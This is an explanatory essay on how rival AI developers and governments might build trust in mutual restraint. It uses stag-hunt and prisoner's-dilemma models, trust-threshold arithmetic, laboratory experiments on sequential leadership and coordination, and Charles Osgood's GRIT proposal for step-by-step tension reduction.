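# Building trust in AI restraint step by step: reciprocal moves and sequential commitments

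## Why rivals who would both gain from restraint still race

Companies and governments competing to build advanced AI can move faster than any of them wants to. Each may believe that a slower pace would make everyone safer, but fear that if it slowed down, a competitor would get ahead. One proposed solution is step-by-step reciprocity, in which one side holds back a little, waits to see whether the other does the same, and holds back further only if it does. The idea dates back to proposals for easing the Cold War arms race.

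Restraint means choosing to delay or not take a step in AI development or deployment. A laboratory that finishes a model and postpones its release shows restraint, and so does a government that caps the computing power its developers may use. Racing means developing AI as fast as one can, whatever the rival does. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several competing firms soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this episode and points out that even after everyone has agreed in public, each firm may still reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

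### Two games

Writers on arms races usually describe this obstacle with one of two simple games. The better known is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at RAND, an American research institute (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). In the game, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

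In the stag hunt, also called the assurance game, two hunters can bring down a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, but a hunter who waits for the stag while his partner chases hares goes home with nothing. Each therefore prefers to hunt the stag only if the other does. The game has two equilibria, outcomes from which neither player gains by changing course alone: both hunt the stag, or both hunt hares. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) traces the difference between this game and the prisoner's dilemma to motive, since players in a stag hunt defect out of fear, while those in a prisoner's dilemma defect out of both fear and greed. Reassurance can remove the fear, but it has no effect on the greed.

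### The trust threshold

A numerical example shows how much reassurance a stag hunt requires. Take a trustworthy actor, meaning one that prefers mutual restraint to racing ahead of a rival who holds back. Its payoffs are these:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | G = 1 | −L = −3 |
| **Race** | 0 | 0 |

If both rivals hold back, each gains G = 1. If only one holds back, it loses L = 3. A rival that races gets 0 whatever the other does. This simplification makes racing the baseline for the other outcomes.

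Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint then has an expected payoff of pG − (1 − p)L, which beats racing's payoff of zero when p is greater than L/(G + L). With G = 1 and L = 3, this trust threshold is 0.75. An actor that estimates p at 0.6 expects 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from holding back, so it races, even though it wants mutual restraint and thinks the rival is more likely than not to hold back. If the rival has the same payoffs and the same belief, both race, and each forgoes the gain of 1 from mutual restraint.

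An opportunist's payoffs differ from this actor's in one cell of the table. It gets 2 from racing against a rival who holds back. Racing is therefore its better choice whether the rival holds back (2 rather than the 1 from mutual restraint) or races (0 rather than −3). Two opportunists are in a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single encounter neither will hold back, however much it trusts the other.

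### Two kinds of doubt

The number p combines two worries, that the rival may be an opportunist and that it may be trustworthy but race anyway out of fear. The chance of restraint is the chance that the rival is trustworthy multiplied by the chance that a trustworthy rival holds back.

Suppose first that trustworthy rivals always hold back. A belief of 0.6 that the rival will hold back then means a 40 percent chance that it is an opportunist, and only evidence about what the rival wants can help. Now suppose that trustworthy rivals may not hold back, and that each side is 90 percent sure the other is trustworthy. Although 0.9 is above the 0.75 threshold, restraint is worthwhile only if each side also thinks a trustworthy rival is more than 83 percent likely to take the risk of holding back (0.75 divided by 0.9). Even two sides that are certain of each other's good intentions can keep racing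 if each doubts that the other trusts it, because racing is the best reply to a rival one expects to race.

The two worries also reinforce each other. A trustworthy actor who is afraid behaves the same way as an opportunist, so a rival's racing looks like evidence of bad intentions even when fear is the only cause. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes this as a vicious cycle in which an AI company that visibly loses trust in a competitor gives that competitor reason to lose trust in return. The paper adds that visible trust can also earn trust. All step-by-step schemes rely on that second possibility.

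### What raises and lowers the threshold

Askell and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Andrew Kydd's work on trust between states, use a table in which all four payoffs can vary. Cooperation means continuing to invest an acceptable amount in safety, and it is rational when its expected value exceeds that of defection. Besides trust, four things favour cooperation: a large gain from mutual cooperation, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from exploiting the other's cooperation, and a bad outcome when both defect.

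The first of these has a large effect in the example. Raising G from 1 to 9 while L stays at 3 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 3/12, or 0.25, so the belief of 0.6, which was too low before, now exceeds it.

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, bases his case for cooperation mainly on gains of this kind. He argues that advanced AI could bring such material abundance and such strong defences that a power that dominated the world would have little more than one that shared it. His illustrative payoffs are +95 for each side if both cooperate, +100 for a lone winner and −100 for the loser, and "±100?" for each side if both seek domination. He expects states to cooperate if they have confidence in each other and make informed, rational choices.

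Taken literally, Drexler's numbers do not quite make the table a stag hunt, because a side sure of winning would still do slightly better by breaking away (100) than by cooperating (95). But the gap is so small that cooperation becomes the better reply to cooperation if a bid for domination has more than a 2.5 percent chance of failing and leaving the bidder in the loser's position. Drexler concedes in a note that the small gap is based on material welfare and may undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an adversary.

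Shared gains lower the threshold only to the extent that a racer cannot collect them too. If an actor gains T by racing ahead of a restrained rival, the threshold becomes L/(G − T + L). In the base example, a T of 0.5 raises it from 0.75 to about 0.86, and a T of 1 raises it to 1, so the actor must be certain that its rival will show restraint. The opportunist has a T of 2, so even certainty is not enough. Large enough shared gains can still make the opportunist prefer mutual restraint. With a G of 9, it does, and its threshold is 0.3.

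A large L works against all this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare some officials' attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". These officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because they find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival. For them, L is much larger than G. If G is 1 and L is 9, the threshold is 0.9.

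### Is the AI race a stag hunt?

Whether this applies to AI depends on what racing ahead is worth. Many proponents of racing assume it is worth a great deal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct their view as a prisoner's dilemma in which a side that races alone gets 4 and a side that holds back alone gets 0, while each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) arrives at the same structure by measuring a country's security as its own AI capability minus a weighted share of its opponent's. It uses this measure because it treats defeat by a stronger opponent as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a prospective one. A country that pauses alone always loses on that measure.

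In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing from the same two premises used to justify it. They accept that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational actors who put survival first. But they argue that a project promising such an advantage would give nuclear-armed rivals a reason to attack before it was finished. The project would also require progress so fast that its builders might lose control of the result. If they kept control, the few people in charge would hold a dominant position over their own country as well. A state that puts survival first should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and should build it only if it expects a rival to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name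 for the stag hunt.

Calling the race a stag hunt leaves unclear how much trust restraint requires. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating alone (their printed table swaps the last two, which contradicts their text). With these payoffs, cooperation is the better choice if the chance that the other side cooperates is above 1/9. They conclude that verification, the checking of a promised restraint by inspection or technical means, could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. Elsewhere they imagine a United States on the verge of superintelligence that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds and a 20 percent chance that China builds if it does not. It counts both as equal disasters, so it builds. In that example, which is also a stag hunt, restraint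 is the better choice only if the chance of China's restraint is above 90 percent, and most realistic inspection schemes could not provide that much assurance.

Abraham and colleagues at RAND give a condition that determines which of the two games applies. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace human thought in most economic and military tasks) receives A, the second receives B, and both pay a shared cost c if either accelerates. A country that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's expected payoff, before subtracting c, by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this first-mover gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, both mutual caution and mutual acceleration are stable.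 Their payoffs imply that the trust threshold in the second case is the first-mover gain divided by c. A gain of 3 and a shared cost of 4 give a threshold of 0.75, as in the base example.

So the race can change from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, or back, as people's estimate of the danger changes. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the change depends on the chance that a newly built superintelligence ends in catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once that chance passes 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. The post is right that this point stays the same however bad it is to lose to the rival. But how bad losing is does affect how much trust the players need, and just above that point they need almost complete trust. Suppose catastrophe is nine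 times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good. At a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, restraint is the better choice only if the probability that the rival also holds back is at least about 0.81. At a 20 percent chance, that threshold falls to about 0.44.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a similar middle ground in their preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two states that must each race or pause, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes all and the technology is very likely to work, racing is the only stable outcome in their model as long as catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does. In between, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on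 trust. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that adjust their speed continuously, and also find that only racing is possible at low risk, only pacing at high risk, and either in the middle.

The stag-hunt reading thus holds only if decision-makers see the danger as large and shared, and doubt that a winner could escape it. A leader who expects to control whatever he builds is an opportunist in the sense used above, however sincerely he talks about safety. Askell and colleagues are more cautious than the later writers and leave open whether AI development will become a problem of this kind. They point out that rivals meet repeatedly, and that the prospect of retaliation and reward can make the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma more like those of a stag hunt. They also acknowledge that their analysis is simplified, since restraint comes in degrees and a company may be unable to tell whether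 another is keeping its side of an agreement.

### Dividing restraint into steps

Restraint comes in degrees, which complicates the theory but gives the players an opportunity. Drexler lists the fear that an adversary will exploit any move toward cooperation among the obstacles, and holds that realistic paths to mutual security must be incremental. Suppose the restraint in the base example is divided into ten equal steps, and a player gains 0.1 from each step if the rival reciprocates and loses 0.3 if the rival races. The threshold for taking a single step is still 0.75, because the gain and the loss have shrunk in proportion. At a belief of 0.6, however, the expected loss on the first step is only 0.06, compared with 0.6 for full restraint, and the player sees the rival's response before the second step is due.

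The psychologist Charles Osgood based GRIT, his procedure for reducing international tension, on this idea. Economists have studied partnerships that start with small stakes and raise them as each side proves reliable. In both, a side risks a small early loss to learn about its rival. A matching step is weaker evidence of good faith if opportunists would make it too, and an opportunist who looks ahead has a reason to match the small steps and wait to exploit a large one.

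## The first move in a stag hunt, in theory and in the laboratory

A step-by-step scheme begins with one side holding back before it knows what the other will do. When rivals choose at the same time, each has to guess the other's choice. If one rival (the leader) chooses first and in full view, the other (the follower) knows that choice before making its own.

### Solving the game backwards

Game theorists solve games of this kind by backward induction. They first work out what the last player to move would do in each situation it might face, then what the earlier player should do given that. The payoffs here are those of the base example.

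If a trustworthy follower sees the leader hold back, it gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by racing, so it holds back. If it sees the leader race, it gets −3 by holding back and 0 by racing, so it races. A leader that knows this expects 1 from holding back and 0 from racing, so it holds back. Backward induction thus rules out mutual racing, which is a stable outcome when two trustworthy actors choose at the same time.

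Moving in sequence helps because the follower sees the leader's move before choosing and so takes no risk. If two sides choose simultaneously, they may still race even when each is 90 percent sure of the other's character, since each can doubt that the other will risk holding back. A leader whose move is visible doesn't need to wonder whether the follower trusts it. It expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 from holding back, so it holds back.

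Moving first removes the fear between trustworthy actors, but the leader may still face an opportunist. An opportunist that sees the leader hold back will race and collect 2, leaving the leader with −3. The leader should therefore hold back only if the follower is more than 75 percent likely to be trustworthy, the same threshold as before.

An opportunist that moves first can get its payoff of 2 only by racing while the follower holds back, and a follower that has just seen it race will not hold back. The opportunist therefore faces the same choice as a trustworthy leader and holds back at the same threshold. This means an opportunist and a trustworthy actor can reach mutual restraint if the opportunist goes first, but the follower learns little about the leader's character from that first move.

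This result holds only if the leader cannot take its move back. A laboratory that postpones a release in March can release the model in April, after its rival has postponed too. A follower that fears this is again risking 3 to gain 1, and needs to be 75 percent sure that the leader will keep its word.

Going first is riskier with more followers. Suppose a leader faces three rivals, is 90 percent sure that each will hold back if it goes first, and loses the full 3 if even one of them races. If the rivals' characters are independent, the chance that all three hold back is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. At those odds the leader races, though it would have gone first against any one of them alone.

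### Who should lead

If the sides differ, the one that would lose less if its trust were misplaced should go first. Suppose both gain 1 from mutual restraint and each thinks the other is trustworthy with probability 0.6, but the first would lose 3 by holding back alone and the second only 1. The first expects a payoff of −0.6 from leading. The second has a threshold of 0.5 and expects 0.2, so it can lead, and the first can then follow without risk.

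In a technology race, the company in front often risks less by making the first move toward restraint. A company with a long lead can lose a few months and still be ahead, while the same delay may put a close second out of contention. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that the larger a front-runner's lead, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. They also warn against assuming that being first to develop a technology is always valuable, since late entrants can learn from the pioneer's research and often do better. Where that holds, no company loses much by restraining itself first.

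The side in front is also more dangerous as a follower. If the laggard holds back first, the front-runner may be able to win the race, and that temptation can turn it into an opportunist. But a front-runner that expects to win anyway may see little to gain from mutual restraint. If it would lose only 1 by holding back alone and gain 0.2 from mutual restraint, its threshold is 0.83, higher than the exposed side's in the original example. The threshold depends on the loss relative to the gain, and a strong position can reduce both.

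A leader may also know something the follower does not. A laboratory's own tests may convince it that the next generation of models is more dangerous than its rivals believe. If it delays a release, the delay gives those rivals evidence of the danger. A follower that values mutual restraint at 1 and racing alone at 2 will exploit the delay, unless the delay persuades it that mutual restraint is worth 3, in which case it will hold back too.

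Even when it is clear who should lead, each side may prefer to wait for the other, because both get 1 if the sequence succeeds but only the leader can end up with −3.

### Do leaders rely on followers?

Backward induction assumes that a leader will count on the follower to act in the follower's own interest. Beard and Beil (1994) tested this in *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?* with a two-player game. The leader could end the game and take $9.75, leaving $3 for the follower, or let the follower choose between two outcomes. In the first, the leader got $10 and the follower got $5. In the second, the leader got $3 and the follower got $4.75. A follower who cared only about money would choose the first, which paid both players more.

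Two-thirds of the leaders took the sure $9.75. Beard and Beil concluded that people are often unwilling to rely on others' self-interest, even though nearly all followers act on it. *What drives failure to maximize payoffs in the lab?* (Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn, 2011) collects the results of this experiment and several successors, and adds a new experiment with 120 participants in Paris. The table below uses the paper's figures. The third column, calculated from the payoffs, gives the lowest chance of a good answer at which relying on the follower earns at least as much on average as taking the sure amount.

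| Experiment | Decisions by leaders | Threshold | Leaders who relied | Followers who answered well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard and Beil, original payoffs | 35 | 96% | 34% | 83% |
| Beard and Beil, sure payoff cut to $7 | 25 | 57% | 80% | 100% |
| Beard and Beil, follower loses $2 by answering badly | 32 | 96% | 53% | 100% |
| Beard and Beil, more equal payoffs | 26 | 95% | 69% | 100% |
| Goeree and Holt, follower loses 60 cents | 25 | 86% | 84% | 100% |
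| Goeree and Holt, follower loses 2 cents | 25 | 86% | 48% | 75% |
| Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn, original payoffs | 300 | 96% | 49% | 84% |
| Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn, more equal payoffs | 300 | 95% | 43% | 72% |

With the original payoffs, a leader risked $6.75 to gain 25 cents. Only 10 of the 12 followers who got the chance gave the good answer, so relying on them earned about $8.83 on average, less than the sure $9.75, and the cautious majority of leaders were right. The case that leaders were too cautious rests on Beard and Beil's other versions, in which every follower answered well. But those samples were also small, and a leader who needed to be 95 percent sure couldn't have known in advance that followers would answer so well.

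The differences between versions are more informative. When Beard and Beil cut the leader's sure payoff to $7, which lowered the threshold to 57 percent, four-fifths of leaders relied on the follower. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt changed only the follower's payoffs. When a bad response cost the follower 2 cents instead of 60, fewer followers responded well, and the leaders seem to have anticipated this.

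In Paris, the participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and the followers chose without knowing what the leader had done. With the original payoffs, only 12 of the 30 followers gave the good answer every time, so the bad answers did not come from just a few erratic people. A bad answer always lost the follower money if the leader had relied on them. Making the payoffs more equal, in case followers resented earning less than the leader, did not help.

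A leader in the stag hunt must also consider that a trustworthy follower may fail to answer through error or inattention. Suppose a leader is 85 percent sure that its rival is trustworthy, above the threshold of 0.75. If trustworthy rivals fail to answer 16 percent of the time, as in the Paris experiment with the original payoffs, the chance of a good answer is 0.85 × 0.84, or about 0.71. That is below the threshold, so the leader should race.

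### Followers who gain by exploiting the leader

In these games the follower earned more by cooperating once the leader had. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, however, the follower earns more by defecting, and backward induction predicts that the leader will foresee this and defect too. Some real followers return cooperation even though defecting would earn them more, so a leader has to judge how many will do so.

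Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007), in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, asked the players in such a game, and in a small bargaining game, what they expected of each other. About 80 percent of the leaders acted sensibly given those expectations, either maximizing their earnings or weighing them against a wish to return kindness. Nearly all the rest, unlike many leaders in the Beard and Beil game, were kinder than the theory could explain.

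*Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2009) compares how the same people act when moving first and when moving second. Those who cooperate as first movers are more likely than those who defect to return cooperation as second movers. This may be because some people like cooperating, or because people expect others to act as they would themselves. In the second case, an opportunist would expect a cooperative first move to be exploited, and so would not make one. Under either explanation, a cooperative first move is better evidence of character than the theory implies, at least among laboratory participants.

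Long chains of moves are less predictable. In *Higher-Order Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Calford and Chakraborty (2021) had four players move in turn. Most participants were self-interested and had accurate beliefs about others' preferences, but the group reached the backward-induction outcome less than 5 percent of the time. Each player had to judge what the others believed as well as what they wanted, and a leader facing several companies in succession has the same difficulty.

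Moving first can reduce cooperation when one side's contribution makes the other's less necessary. Gächter and colleagues (2009) studied pairs who paid for a shared good, where a leader could contribute little and leave the follower to make up the difference. In one version, pairs contributed less in total when they moved in turn than when they chose at the same time. Followers would punish leaders who gave too little, at their own expense, but would not reward those who gave generously. AI restraint would resemble this game if one laboratory's caution made the world safe enough that its rivals felt they could go faster.

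### When nobody sees the first move

In theory, a follower who cannot see the leader's choice is in the same position as one who chooses at the same time as the leader. Some economists have suspected that people nevertheless behave differently in the two cases. According to the idea of virtual observability, just knowing that someone else has already chosen affects people much as seeing the choice would.

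In *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and “Weak Link” Coordination Games*, Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004) tested whether players in a three-person stag hunt do better when they choose in sequence, even if they can't see the earlier choices. In this weak-link game, each player picks a number from 1 to 7, and the lowest number in the group determines how much everyone can earn. If all pick 7, each earns 1.3. If all pick 1, each earns 0.7. A player who picks 7 while someone else picks 1 earns only 0.1. Choosing in sequence helped by about one level on the seven-level scale, an effect Weber and colleagues describe as not substantial.

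Li (2007), in *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?*, traced the effect to another feature of the design. The groups had stayed together for several rounds and learned the results after each one, so the followers could see what the leader had done last time. Li repeated the experiment with undergraduates in Shanghai, using fixed groups of three for ten rounds, and got the same improvement. When he then reshuffled the groups after every round, the improvement disappeared, and the average choice fell from 3.3 at the start to about 1.2 in the last three rounds.

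That last test involved only nine people, but Li also ran a two-player stag hunt with 42 others, who changed partners each round. Its payoffs imply a trust threshold of 0.5. Players chose the cooperative option 21 percent of the time when they moved in sequence without seeing each other's choices, and 23 percent of the time when they moved simultaneously. Results varied widely between sessions, so Li could have missed a modest effect.

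A newer experiment found a similar result. Capra, Holt and Lin (2025), in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, had 108 participants play a trust game in which an investor chose how much to send and a trustee chose how much to return, without seeing each other's choices. Investors sent an average of 1.94 units out of 4 when they moved first and 1.98 when they moved second, and the amounts trustees returned hardly changed either.

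In a second game, Capra and colleagues asked two players to claim between 4 and 8 units, one after the other, without showing the second player the first claim. Both received the lower claim, and if the claims differed, the lower claimant got a bonus of 1 and the higher claimant paid a penalty of 1. Theory predicts that selfish players will claim the minimum, and 37 percent of first movers did so, compared with 15 percent of second movers. If anything, moving first made these players more guarded. Neither game is a stag hunt, because each has only one stable outcome for selfish players, but the results give no reason to expect a hidden first move to encourage cooperation.

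So an AI laboratory that quietly slows down should not count on its rivals to follow. They may see part of what it does, however, and AI developers usually have this kind of partial view of one another.

Making a move visible can require a sacrifice beyond the move itself. Masiliūnas (2017), in *Overcoming Coordination Failure in a Critical Mass Game*, let players choose an action and then decide whether to pay to show it to their group. Half of the groups that had settled on a poor outcome escaped it when showing the action was cheap, but none did when it was expensive. To show its restraint, an AI company might have to let inspectors in or reveal how it trains its models.

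### Leading by example

Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, made the first move fully visible. They recruited 108 people at the University of Kent and had most of them play the weak-link game in groups of four. Groups of that size usually sink to low numbers. Some groups chose simultaneously, while in others one player chose first and the rest saw the number before choosing. This leader was either appointed by the computer or was simply the first person to choose, depending on the game. Each game lasted ten rounds, and after each round the players learned only the lowest number in their group.

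Followers chose higher numbers when the leader did, though on average they stayed about half a level below the leader. After a leader chose 7, followers averaged 5.5, compared with 3.0 for players in groups of four without a leader. Followers also chose higher numbers than players in leaderless groups of three, so the leader did more than reduce the number of people whose choices remained uncertain.

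Leadership also helped some groups recover after cooperation had failed. In 37 of the led groups, the lowest number chosen was 1 at some point. Twelve of these groups later raised it to 5 or more, in every case after a leader chose 6 or 7. None of the 26 leaderless groups that had fallen to 1 did so. This is the most encouraging result for a step-by-step scheme, because it suggests that a visible first move can work even after cooperation has broken down. But most of the 37 led groups did not recover, and 10 of them stayed at 1 for all ten rounds.

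Cartwright and colleagues mostly blame the leaders, who chose 7 only about a third of the time and 1 about a quarter of the time. In the first round, leaders did not choose reliably higher numbers than players without a leader. Some leaders, however, kept choosing 7 in groups that never improved. Leaders who had volunteered tended to choose lower numbers after a round with a low minimum, when the group most needed an example.

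Their caution made financial sense, because setting a good example benefited the group more than the leader. A leader could guarantee 0.70 by choosing 1, while a leader who chose 7 needed every follower to choose at least 4 to match that. Appointed leaders who chose 7 earned an average of 0.64, less than the guaranteed amount, while their followers earned 0.81. Volunteers who chose 7 earned 0.82, and their followers earned 0.95.

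Volunteers led no better than appointed leaders. Cartwright and colleagues suggest that many of the people who believed in leading by example preferred to wait for someone else to lead. A player who intended to choose 1 had no such reason to wait, since 1 pays 0.70 to leaders and followers alike. AI companies could wait in the same way if each hopes that another will announce the first pause.

In one of two other experiments that Cartwright and colleagues describe, a leader read out a prepared statement urging everyone to coordinate, which worked in pairs but not in groups of ten. In the other, the same member of each group of ten led by example in every round. The group's numbers rose at once, but stayed up only if everyone could see the lowest choice from earlier rounds. Larger groups seem to need an actual example and a way to check that everyone is still following it.

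### From students to firms and states

Nobody in these experiments had much to lose. The participants in Kent earned an average of £8.82, and those in the study by Capra and colleagues earned an average of $20.86. Most of Li's participants earned between $1 and $2 for half an hour, which was good pay for a student in Shanghai at the time. A government that believes it could lose a war, or a company that believes it could go bankrupt, faces a far larger L relative to G. The share of students who led or followed is therefore a poor guide to how many firms or states would do the same.

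The direction of the effects is a better guide. Leaders took more risks when their safe alternative was worse, and followers responded more reliably when they stood to lose more from a bad response. Both results fit the trust threshold, which depends on the ratio of losses to gains and not on their absolute size. Reducing what a company loses if nobody follows should therefore make it more willing to lead, and increasing what rivals lose by not following should make them more likely to follow.

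The players in Kent were mostly strangers who chose anonymously, but relationships also affect how well groups coordinate. In *The Surprising Capacity of the Company You Keep*, Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2019) measured how close group members felt to one another. They found that closer groups were more likely to reach good outcomes in weak-link games, and replicated the result. AI researchers who have worked together at several companies may do better than the strangers in Kent, while hostile governments may well do worse.

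Players in the laboratory also had advantages that rivals in an AI race might lack. They knew the payoffs, read the leader's number without error and could try again in the next round. The groups that recovered in Kent needed those further rounds, since they had already failed at least once. Askell and colleagues warn that if AI progress is fast enough, responsible development may resemble a game that rivals play only once. A leader whose rivals didn't follow its first move would then have no second round in which to set a better example.

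## Osgood's GRIT and its laboratory tests

GRIT, short for "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", is Charles Osgood's plan for easing the Cold War arms race. One side starts by taking a series of small steps, and keeps taking them for some time even if the rival ignores the first few. Osgood, who taught at the University of Illinois, set out an early version in *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960) and a fuller one in his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962).

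### The spiral and its reversal

Osgood saw the arms race as a spiral in which each side's threats provoke equal threats from the other. According to a summary of his proposal in the American magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), he also wanted to end a waiting game in which each side did nothing while trying to force the other to concede. His remedy relied on the same reciprocity, since concessions might also bring concessions in return. He called the result "an arms race in reverse".

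Whether a concession works depends on why the rival is arming. It can reassure a trustworthy rival, but it may only encourage an opportunist. The side that moves first does not know which it faces, so several of Osgood's rules limit what it can lose while it finds out.

### The rules

Osgood's main rules, several of which Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, are these:

1. **Announce the policy and every step.** The initiator declares in public that it means to reduce tension, and announces each step in advance as part of that policy. Otherwise the rival may take a concession for weakness or a budget cut. Until the announcement, the rival should be unable to predict what the step will be or when it will come.
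2. **Invite an answer without demanding one.** Each announcement includes an explicit invitation to reciprocate, but the step does not depend on the rival's accepting it.
3. **Carry out the step on schedule.** The initiator does what it announced, on the announced date, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
4. **Make the step easy to check.** The rival should be able to confirm it without taking the initiator's word.
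5. **Vary the steps.** They should range across science, culture, trade, law and diplomacy as well as arms, and across different parts of the world. No single area then becomes dangerously weak.
6. **Keep the capacity to retaliate.** No step may remove the initiator's ability to answer an attack, whether nuclear or conventional.
7. **Match the risk to the answers.** Steps become riskier only as the rival reciprocates.

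Osgood also insisted that the initiator be sincere, because he thought both allies and enemies would soon see through a propaganda exercise. He wanted the programme to continue for a considerable time, even if the rival did not respond at once or a crisis broke out elsewhere.

### One cycle

Suppose two hostile countries fly bomber patrols along their shared border. On 1 March one government announces that it will try to reduce tension through a series of steps, and that it will end its patrols along one stretch of the border on 1 April. It invites the other government to respond however it likes. On 1 April it stops those patrols, which the rival can confirm by radar. It keeps its missiles and remaining bombers ready. In the base example's numbers, this step might be a tenth of full restraint, with 0.1 to gain and 0.3 to lose.

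If the rival makes a concession of similar weight, the next step can be riskier, perhaps two tenths of full restraint. The rival's concession can be unrelated to bombers, such as lifting a trade ban or releasing prisoners.

If the rival does not respond, the initiator keeps taking steps without raising the risk, since a suspicious government may need to see several kept promises before it stops looking for a trick. The next step might be a proposal to exchange scientists. But ten unanswered steps that each lose the initiator 0.3 add up to a loss of 3, as much as it would lose from full restraint against a racing rival. An initiator that expects a long silence therefore needs steps that lose it very little, although a step that loses it almost nothing may also give the rival very little information.

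If the other side responds with only a token gesture, such as scrapping two obsolete aircraft, the initiator can welcome it publicly and keep its next step about as small as the last one.

If the rival exploits the concession by moving its own bombers into the gap, the initiator restores its patrols there and explains why. It does only enough to cancel the rival's gain, because a larger reprisal could restart the spiral. It continues the rest of the programme and still invites the rival to reciprocate.

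### How GRIT differs from tit-for-tat and from a treaty

Researchers have often compared GRIT with tit-for-tat, a strategy that usually starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat won two computer tournaments organized by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. The second had 62 entries, and the competitors knew that tit-for-tat had won the first. Many designed their strategies specifically to counter it, according to *direct reciprocity*, an online text on repeated games.

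The two approaches differ most after cooperation has broken down. Two tit-for-tat players who are both racing will race forever, because each waits for the other to stop. GRIT gives one of them a reason to stop first. But against a rival that always races, a GRIT player takes smaller losses repeatedly, while a tit-for-tat player in the base example loses 3 on its opening move and nothing afterwards.

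A tit-for-tat player also doesn't explain its strategy, so the opponent has to infer the pattern from the moves. A GRIT player explains what it is doing and lets the opponent choose how to respond.

In a treaty, by contrast, both sides must agree before either acts on what each will give up, whether the two concessions are equal and how to check them. Disagreement on any of these points can delay the treaty for years. GRIT avoids this bargaining. Osgood described it as "more like courtship than marriage", though he thought unilateral steps might also give negotiations the momentum they lacked.

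However, the rival has promised nothing, so the initiator cannot accuse it of breaking a promise. The initiator also has less control over where the exchange leads. Clinton St. Quarterly suggests that this is why both superpowers preferred to negotiate, even after Moscow had responded quickly to President Kennedy's unilateral steps of 1963.

### Arms races with poker chips

Psychologists began to study such conflicts with games in which players could disarm by degrees. In *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues (1965) gave each player 20 tokens. Half of the pairs used tokens with a missile on one side and a factory on the other, and the rest used plain white and blue chips. In each round a player could turn any number of missiles into factories. In effect, a player lost 1 unit for each missile given up, and the other player gained 2. Each player earned 20 if both disarmed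 completely and nothing if neither disarmed. A player who disarmed completely while the other kept every missile lost 20, and the other gained 40.

Sixty-four pairs of male students played 55 rounds, and the experimenters told each player after every round what his partner had done. By the last five rounds, 26 pairs had disarmed almost completely, 17 had hardly disarmed and 21 were in between. Pairs in games like this tend to settle into a pattern and seldom leave it, so the 17 armed pairs were in the kind of deadlock that Osgood wanted to break.

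Personality did little to explain which pairs ended up disarmed. The groups' average scores did not reliably differ on any of five measures, including willingness to take risks and support for international cooperation. The one exception was that pairs in which both players were comfortable with ambiguity were more likely to end up disarmed. One student who campaigned for disarmament kept rearming at his partner's expense, and said afterwards that the chance to make a killing had been too tempting.

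The experiment also included a slower version of the game, with the same possible outcomes and payoffs. Players made 20 small moves in each round, turning no more than two tokens at a time, and learned nothing about their partner's choice until the round was over. Pairs that began with this version seemed more likely to end up disarmed, although the difference was smaller when the tokens were missiles. Dividing a decision into small moves may therefore encourage restraint even before either player knows what the other has done. The evidence for this is weak, and the experiment did not test GRIT, since the players announced nothing and neither followed a set strategy.

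Pilisuk later tested the proposal itself, first with Paul Skolnick in 1968. *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984) describes a game in which players could ask to inspect the other side's weapons, refuse an inspection or launch a surprise attack. The experimenter's confederate played tit-for-tat in one version and a conciliatory strategy in another. Both strategies moved the real players markedly toward disarmament, so this comparison shows no clear advantage for GRIT.

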